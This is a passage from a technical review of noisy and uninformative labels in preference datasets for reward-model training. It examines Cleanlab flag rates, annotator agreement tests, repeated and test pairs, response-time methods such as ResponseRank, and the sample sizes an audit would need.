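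Reversing or softening the suspicious labels helped in the full pipeline. Reward models trained this way performed steadily on three validation sets, two of which used GPT-4's labels, and made the reinforcement learning step more stable. According to GPT-4 Turbo, the resulting chatbots improved more on harmful prompts than on helpful ones. But reversing every upset would destroy information about the size of the reward gaps.

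### Labels that Cleanlab flags

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give more recent estimates in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a classifier's predictions and flags labels that look wrong.

| Dataset | What the label records | Labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm above the median | 118,251 | 1.4% |
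| HelpSteer | Helpfulness score above the median | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score above the median | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Not described | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (votes from online forums) | Not described | 355,456 | 47.8% |

In the first three rows, Pan and colleagues labeled each response by whether its score was above the median, so these are not preference labels. If the median helpfulness score is 3, responses scoring 4 and 3 get different labels, while responses scoring 3 and 0 get the same one. The small percentages show that a classifier can usually tell high scores from low ones, which is much easier than choosing between two good answers. This probably explains why Cleanlab flagged 6% of UltraFeedback while an independent reward model contradicted 20–30% of its preference labels.

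For HH-RLHF, the number of labels is exactly twice the number of pairs in the public training file (160,800). The researchers may therefore have labelled each chosen response as good and each rejected one as bad. That would produce many apparent errors even if every preference was right, because a response can win one comparison and still be worse than the loser of another. Suppose all rewards come from the same distribution and the better response always wins. The better of two responses then falls below the median a quarter of the time, and the worse one falls above it equally often. Even the best possible classifier that sees one response at a time would contradict 25% of these labels.

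Other evidence makes it unlikely that nearly half of SHP is worthless. In the tests by Pukdee and colleagues, a reward model trained on SHP did better on UltraFeedback than models trained on HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF. A model would learn almost nothing from a dataset with 48% of its labels reversed. So most flagged SHP labels are more likely hard to predict from a single response than wrong.

What a developer should do with a flagged label depends on whether it is wrong or uninformative, because reversing it recovers information only if it is wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, found that removing suspicious labels worked better than reversing them. This would make sense if many of those labels were uninformative rather than backwards. But the benchmark has no record of which labels are wrong, and evaluates each method by the language models it produces.

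### Agreement with a held-out annotator

Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong preferences in HelpSteer3 are more reproducible than weak ones. They hid one annotator's score at a time, kept the case if the other annotators agreed on which response was better, and checked whether the hidden score favored the same response.

| Average strength of the other scores | Hidden scores | Agreement |
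|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

These results are weak evidence that almost none of the labels are coin flips. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the agreement is conditional on the other annotators agreeing, but the dataset's own filter is a bigger problem. After filtering, the only retained scores that can disagree in direction are −1 and 1, so a hidden score can contradict the others only if both of the others are "slightly better". Every possible disagreement therefore falls in the first row, and the 100% in the other two rows was guaranteed.

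The counts support this explanation. If each of the 2,467 pairs in the test has three scores, a unanimous pair supplies three hidden scores and a split pair supplies one. A total of 7,165 hidden scores then requires 118 split pairs, which is exactly the number of disagreements in the first row. The test therefore mostly measures the share of split pairs that the filter let through, and it provides little evidence about how often the original annotators would have agreed.

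### What range is defensible

| Dataset | Stand-in | Figure | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 57,477 votes | Ties | 31% | Probably includes "both are bad"; similar chatbots meet more often |
| Chatbot Arena, 1.8 million votes | Ties; "both are bad" | 18.7%; 17.0% | Users' standards rise over time |
| MT-Bench; PandaLM | Ties | 30%; 11% | Only six and five chatbots |
| HelpSteer3; HelpSteer2 | Scores that average to zero | 5.6%; 22% | The filter had already removed strong disagreement |
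| Llama 2 helpfulness data | Labels the reward model got wrong | 37% | Includes the model's own errors |
| UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, TuluDPO, ORPO | Labels a reward model contradicted | 20–30% | Includes the model's errors and honest upsets |
| HH-RLHF | Negative average gap | 25% | The models trained on the same labels |
| HH-RLHF | Bands that teach a model nothing | 20% | The sorting itself weakens these labels |
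| Five public datasets | Labels Cleanlab flagged | 1.4–47.8% | Labels describe single responses |
| HelpSteer3 | Held-out scores that disagreed | 0–3.65% | The filter rules out most disagreement |

These percentages can't be averaged or combined into one range because they measure different things. A tie and a flagged label may have nothing in common, and some of the labels counted in these figures are quite informative.

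Agreement rates give only loose limits on the share of labels that could be coin flips, but these limits need few assumptions. The share is at most 74% in HH-RLHF, at most 55% among OpenAI's labelers, and at most 40–60% in the four datasets that the independent reward model scored, provided it hadn't trained on them. In each case, the share could also be zero. For HH-RLHF, a reasonable guess is that a fifth of the labels are close to uninformative about which response is better, since both the band experiment and GPT-4's choices support that estimate. But HH-RLHF dates from 2022 and compares responses from fairly weak models, so that guess shouldn't be applied to newer data.

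## Detecting uninformative labels

Estimates for public datasets are imprecise mainly because most pairs come with one label and nothing else. A developer who is still collecting data can add pairs with known answers, record how long each choice takes, and ask annotators to label some pairs again. This extra data helps distinguish kinds of uninformative label that look the same when only a single choice is recorded.

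### Repeats by the same annotator

Suppose annotators label some pairs twice, a few days apart, and give the same answer 80% of the time. Assume that attentive annotators always repeat their choice, and that everyone clicks at random on a share ε of occasions, independently each time. Both labels are then careful with probability (1 − ε)², and otherwise they match half the time:

agreement = ½ + ½(1 − ε)²

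An agreement rate of 80% gives ε = 22.5%. If annotators are instead indifferent on certain pairs and flip a coin both times, the two labels differ on half of those pairs and match on the rest, so 80% agreement means that annotators are indifferent on 40% of all pairs.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring annotators by having them label the same pair twice. Its formula assumes that a lapse affects both labels, which gives the 40% estimate. If lapses are independent, the formula gives nearly twice the true random-click rate.

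The 80% has at least two other possible explanations, and the pattern of contradictions helps to choose among them:

| Explanation | Random labels | Where annotators contradict themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone lapses occasionally | 22.5% | On all pairs |
| Everyone is indifferent on the same pairs | 40% | Only on those pairs |
| Some annotators always click at random | 40% | On all pairs, but only those annotators |
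| Nobody clicks at random, and every reward gap is 2.1 | 0% | On all pairs |

A second annotator can reveal shared indifference. If the first annotator's contradictory answers come from occasional lapses, the second contradicts themselves on 20% of the pairs where the first did, the same rate as on other pairs. If they come from shared indifference, the second contradicts themselves on 50% of those pairs and 12.5% of the rest.

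Indifference may also be specific to one annotator, in which case that annotator has to label the same pairs several times. With four labels per pair, independent lapses produce 3–1 splits on 32% of pairs and 2–2 splits on 6%. Indifference on 40% of pairs produces 3–1 splits on 20% of all pairs and 2–2 splits on 15%.

Repeating pairs cannot distinguish the first row of the table from the last, however many repeats there are, because both predict the same chance of a contradiction on every pair. In practice reward gaps vary, so careful annotators contradict themselves mostly on close pairs, while lapses affect all pairs. In the repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants changed slight preferences more often than strong ones, which suggests close calls or indifference, but the difference is only 1.4 standard errors.

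Liu, Wang and colleagues prefer giving annotators repeated pairs to having an expert check their labels, because a careful annotator and a careful expert may disagree. If 60% of people prefer one response, two careful people agree only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two people clicking at random. For three of four preference datasets, they calculate that an expert would have to check about 100 to 500 labels per annotator to judge reliably whether that person is paying attention. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to check a few hundred of them every week.

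Their argument assumes that the 60–40 split comes from people who each have a fixed preference. If each person instead chooses the more popular response 60% of the time, even a careful annotator will agree with their own earlier label only 52% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from random clicking. Repeating close pairs therefore doesn't separate careless annotators from careful ones who are uncertain.

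Repeating a question in different words tests whether answers depend on the wording. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, answers that do suggest that people are constructing their preferences on the spot. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were, so developers can't replace repeated questions by recruiting people with particular traits.

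### Pairs with an obvious answer

If every attentive annotator would choose the same response, any mistake must come from a random click. As with lapses in psychophysics, the random-click rate is then twice the error rate λ:

ε = 2λ

If passing requires getting at least 16 of 20 such test pairs right, someone who always clicks at random has only a 0.6% chance of passing. An annotator who clicks at random on 20% of pairs (ε = 0.2) passes 96% of the time, which is reasonable. But one who does so on half the pairs (ε = 0.5) still passes 41% of the time, so the test misses many annotators who read only half the time.

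The test pairs need to have very obvious answers. If the reward gap is 4, careful annotators get 1.8% of the pairs wrong, and the developer would report a random-click rate of 3.6% even if nobody clicked at random. Test pairs also can't measure indifference, because nobody is indifferent when the answer is obvious. And if annotators skim only when a comparison looks difficult, the measured rate will be too low for the rest of the data.

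Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend test pairs that look like ordinary ones. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared such pairs with obvious checks that tell the annotator to select a particular response. Annotators who answered every test correctly were also more accurate on the other pairs, and this difference was larger when the tests were disguised.

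Liu, Cai and colleagues chose test pairs by keeping those on which a reward model's predictions were most confident. On most of six datasets, its predictions for the top 10% of pairs matched the human labels more than 90% of the time. This method is convenient but partly circular. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, some of the supposedly obvious pairs will have a long, bad answer marked as correct, and careful annotators will fail them. The researchers suggest having experts check the selected pairs, which would fix this as long as the experts don't see the model's choice first.

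A bonus for passing can also weaken effort when there are many test pairs, because luck matters less and an annotator who knows the pass mark can safely do just enough to pass. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that as the number of checks grows, pay that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal outcome faster than a single bonus for passing does.

### Language models that pass the checks

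Passing a test pair shows that someone or something compared the responses, but it no longer shows that a person did. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated survey respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* that even small open models passed every attention check in their test survey.

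How often this happens in real surveys is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the threat and conflates different risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found no chatbot infiltration yet. Both the reply and the study have authors with ties to Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, though an outside researcher told Retraction Watch that the study was rigorous.

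Some checks can still detect AI use. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison in which 98% of Prolific's respondents passed a video check, against 17% of AI agents. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of language model use. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that when agents imitated a whole respondent, the performance of text detectors fell towards chance, but the agents still left distinctive patterns of behaviour. A preference label contains no text to examine, so behavioural checks matter most for labelling.

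Failing a test pair is still good evidence of random clicking, but passing one is now weaker evidence that the labels reflect the annotator's own preferences, because the annotator may have handed the work to a chatbot. A chatbot's labels aren't random and may be quite informative, but about the chatbot's preferences rather than the annotator's. If 20 annotators all use the same chatbot, their labels may reflect little more than one opinion.

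### Swapping the order

When annotators see a pair again with the order swapped, those who contradict themselves have clicked the same side twice. Counting which side they clicked helps distinguish a habit of clicking one side from chance, because random clicking produces about as many left–left pairs of clicks as right–right ones, while a left habit produces only left–left. Suppose annotators contradict themselves on 72 of 400 swapped repeats. An even split of 36 to 36 suggests random clicks, indifference or close calls, while a split of 60 left–left to 12 right–right suggests a left habit in about 12% of the repeats (48 of 400).

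Swapping the order of the two responses does not reveal a labeler's habit of choosing the longer one. The developer can detect this habit by comparing error rates on test pairs where the longer response is clearly worse and pairs where it is clearly better. Labelers who click at random err equally often on both kinds.

### Several annotators per pair

The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates each annotator's accuracy without reference answers. In its simplest form for preferences, it assumes that each pair has a better response, that each annotator finds it with a fixed probability, and that their mistakes are independent.

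Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Carl on 58%, and Ben and Carl on 56%. If all three do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Carl. The model then weights each vote by the log-odds that it is right, which are 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so Ana's vote outweighs the other two combined. With real data, software alternates between estimating which responses are better from the weighted votes and re-estimating the accuracies.

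If Carl clicks at random, he agrees with Ana and with Ben half the time each, which shows that his labels are uninformative. But the 74% agreement between Ana and Ben isn't enough to determine how accurate each of them is, so the method needs at least three informative annotators.

Another approach gives each annotator their own slope. In the version Liu, Cai and colleagues describe, annotator a chooses the first response with probability σ(θₐΔ), where the slope θₐ is 0 for a random clicker and 1 for a fully committed annotator. With the slopes from the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, the least sensitive participant would be right 61% of the time at a gap of 1, and the most sensitive 94%. An annotator with a low slope, like a careless reader, makes few mistakes on obvious pairs, so those pairs can help to distinguish them from a random clicker.

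Both approaches can misclassify annotators with unusual tastes as careless. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs, and on the other half most annotators prefer the longer response while a minority prefers the shorter one. A careful annotator from the minority matches the majority on 50% of pairs, the same rate as someone clicking at random. Repeating pairs can distinguish the two, because the careful annotator gives the same answers again. Test pairs can too, as long as their correct answers don't depend on length.

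Zhao and colleagues add that asking annotators for a written reason may discourage careless voting and help filter it out. This worked better before annotators could have a chatbot write a plausible reason.

High agreement among annotators doesn't rule out a bias they share, such as the effect of prolonged stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. In Xing's reanalysis, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the two bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. Response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, compared with 0.0001 bits for the choice itself. Even using response time, collecting one bit would take at least 29 trials.

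Xing argues that response times could separate a near tie from a large difference that annotators fail to notice. The experiment doesn't quite test this. Its participants could see both bars and mostly noticed large gaps, whereas an annotator who overlooks a wrong drug dose may choose quickly and confidently. Comparing bars also requires no reading, while the length of the responses probably accounts for much of the time spent on preference labelling.

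Annotators may answer quickly because a pair is easy or because they didn't read it. The developer can tell which by checking their accuracy on test pairs they answered quickly. Accuracy of 98% means the pairs were easy, while accuracy of about 50% means the annotators didn't read them.

*ResponseRank*, the method by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses response times to learn the size of reward gaps. It assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences. Grouping by annotator keeps naturally fast people from looking more decided than slow ones. Training then works as follows:

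1. Within each group, sort the comparisons from the fastest answer to the slowest.
2. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 at the end of the list.
3. Train the reward model to make this order probable, using the predicted gap between each chosen and rejected response as that comparison's score.

The probability of an order is the product of the probabilities of successive choices. The probability that a comparison is ranked first is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, and the same rule applies to those that remain. If the predicted gaps are 2 for the fast answer and 1 for the slow one, the observed order has a probability of 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.22, but the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss stays the same. With only one comparison in the group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

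In tests with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61–83% of the data. Real response times from MultiPref did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the extra questions in that dataset, such as those about the reasons for each choice, may have obscured the link between response time and preference.

Other signals worked better on the same data. Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed, which raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a different kind of test set, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. The method also matched Bradley–Terry's final score on that test set with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the annotators' stated strength of preference raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, so ranking by agreement is a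 good use of labels a developer already has, but the gain doesn't justify buying four times as many.

ResponseRank could also make random clicking more harmful. An annotator who sometimes clicks without reading will do so quickly, and the method would treat those clicks as that person's strongest preferences. Grouping by annotator doesn't prevent this, so the developer should remove implausibly fast answers first.

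Old datasets may not allow any of this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the annotator. Without knowing who produced the previous label, a developer can't turn a timestamp into a response time.

### One label per pair

When each pair has a single anonymous label, a developer can only compare that label with a prediction from the rest of the data. The developer can split the data into five parts, train a reward model on four, and calculate its loss on the fifth. Labels that contradict a large predicted reward gap have the highest loss. Training several models and averaging their predictions makes the result depend less on any one training run.

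High loss identifies only some random clicks, even if the predictions are perfect. Among 1,000 labels on pairs with a gap of 4 and ε = 0.2, about 114 favour the worse response, and about 100 of these are random. Flagging all 114 catches half of the 200 random clicks with few false alarms, but the other half have low loss because they match the prediction. With a gap of 0.1, about 480 labels favour the worse response and only about 100 of these are random, so flagging them works hardly better than picking labels at random.

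Cleanlab, the program that Pan and colleagues used, relies on *confident learning*, which uses the data to set the threshold for flagging a label. For each class, it averages the predicted probability of that class over the examples labeled with it. It flags an example if the predicted probability of a different class exceeds that class's average. Suppose the classes are "first response better" and "second response better", and the average for "first" is 0.75. If an annotator chose the second response, the program flags the label when the predicted probability of "first" is 0.85, but not when it is 0.70.

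Confident learning therefore looks for wrong labels, not uninformative ones. On pairs that are nearly tied or leave everyone indifferent, the predictions are close to 0.5 and rarely cross the threshold. Pan and colleagues use the share of flagged labels to decide how much data their training method leaves out, so if many flagged labels are careful choices on close pairs, the method discards good data.

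Like PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, all these tests are limited because they judge labels with a model trained on similar labels. Leaving a label out of training stops the model from memorising it, but the model can still learn a bias that is common in the rest of the data, such as choosing the longer response.

Pan and colleagues' method partly avoids this circularity. It compares each label with predictions for similar texts, measuring similarity with a network that wasn't trained on the noisy labels. But the predictions still come from a model that learned from those labels. A small set of careful labels, collected separately, would be a more independent standard.

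### Loops of comparisons

Checking whether the log-odds around a loop add up to zero needs no repeats or known answers. If chatbot A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.41.

A single loop is rarely conclusive. With 100 votes per pair, the standard error of that sum is 0.35, and the sum would reach two standard errors only with about 300 votes per pair. Xing's test of Chatbot Arena votes therefore combined all the loops among 32 chatbots, using only pairs with at least 100 votes that picked a winner. The misfit it found remained significant when the minimum was 50 votes (p = 0.046) or 200 votes (p = 0.008), but counting ties as half-wins raised the p-value for the original set of pairs to 0.06.

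A failed test doesn't show what caused the misfit. Uninformative labels can also pass, because if every vote were random, all the log-odds would be close to zero, and so would their sum around each loop. The test can't be run on most reward-model datasets, because nearly all their responses appear in only one comparison and so form no loops.

### A small audit

Suppose 50 annotators have produced a dataset, and the developer wants to estimate the random-click rate to within five percentage points. Each annotator could label 20 test pairs and repeat 8 ordinary pairs in reversed order, mixed in with their usual work. The table assumes ε is 0.2 and gives 95% margins of error.

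| Check | Estimate | Needed for ±5 points | In this audit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | Random-click rate, 2λ | 550 | 1,000 | ±3.7 points |
| Swapped repeats | Random-click rate, if occasional lapses cause all contradictions | 350 | 400 | ±4.7 points |
| Side chosen in swapped repeats | Share of repeats with a left habit | 280 | 400 | ±4.2 points |

The margin for the test pairs stays within five points for random-click rates up to 40%. The test-pair estimate includes any habit of clicking left, because someone who always clicks left also gets half of the test pairs wrong.

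The two estimates of the random-click rate should match if lapses are the only problem. Suppose the test pairs give ε = 0.1, and the swapped repeats show 80% agreement with no habit of choosing the left response. Lapses alone would give 90.5% agreement. The lower figure would be expected if annotators also chose at random on about 26% of ordinary pairs, either because they were indifferent or because the responses were nearly tied. A tie button on the repeated pairs would help separate these two explanations.

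Checking every annotator matters more than adding test pairs. If a fifth of annotators always click at random and the 50 are only a sample from a larger workforce, the margin of error for the whole workforce is about ±11 points, because the sample may contain too many or too few random clickers. Reducing it to ±5 points would take about 260 annotators with 20 test pairs each.

None of these checks finds a difference that every annotator overlooks. To look for such differences, the developer could give a specialist 60 randomly chosen ordinary pairs and enough time to check the facts. If the specialist finds no important difference that the annotators missed, pairs with such a difference probably make up less than 5% of the dataset.
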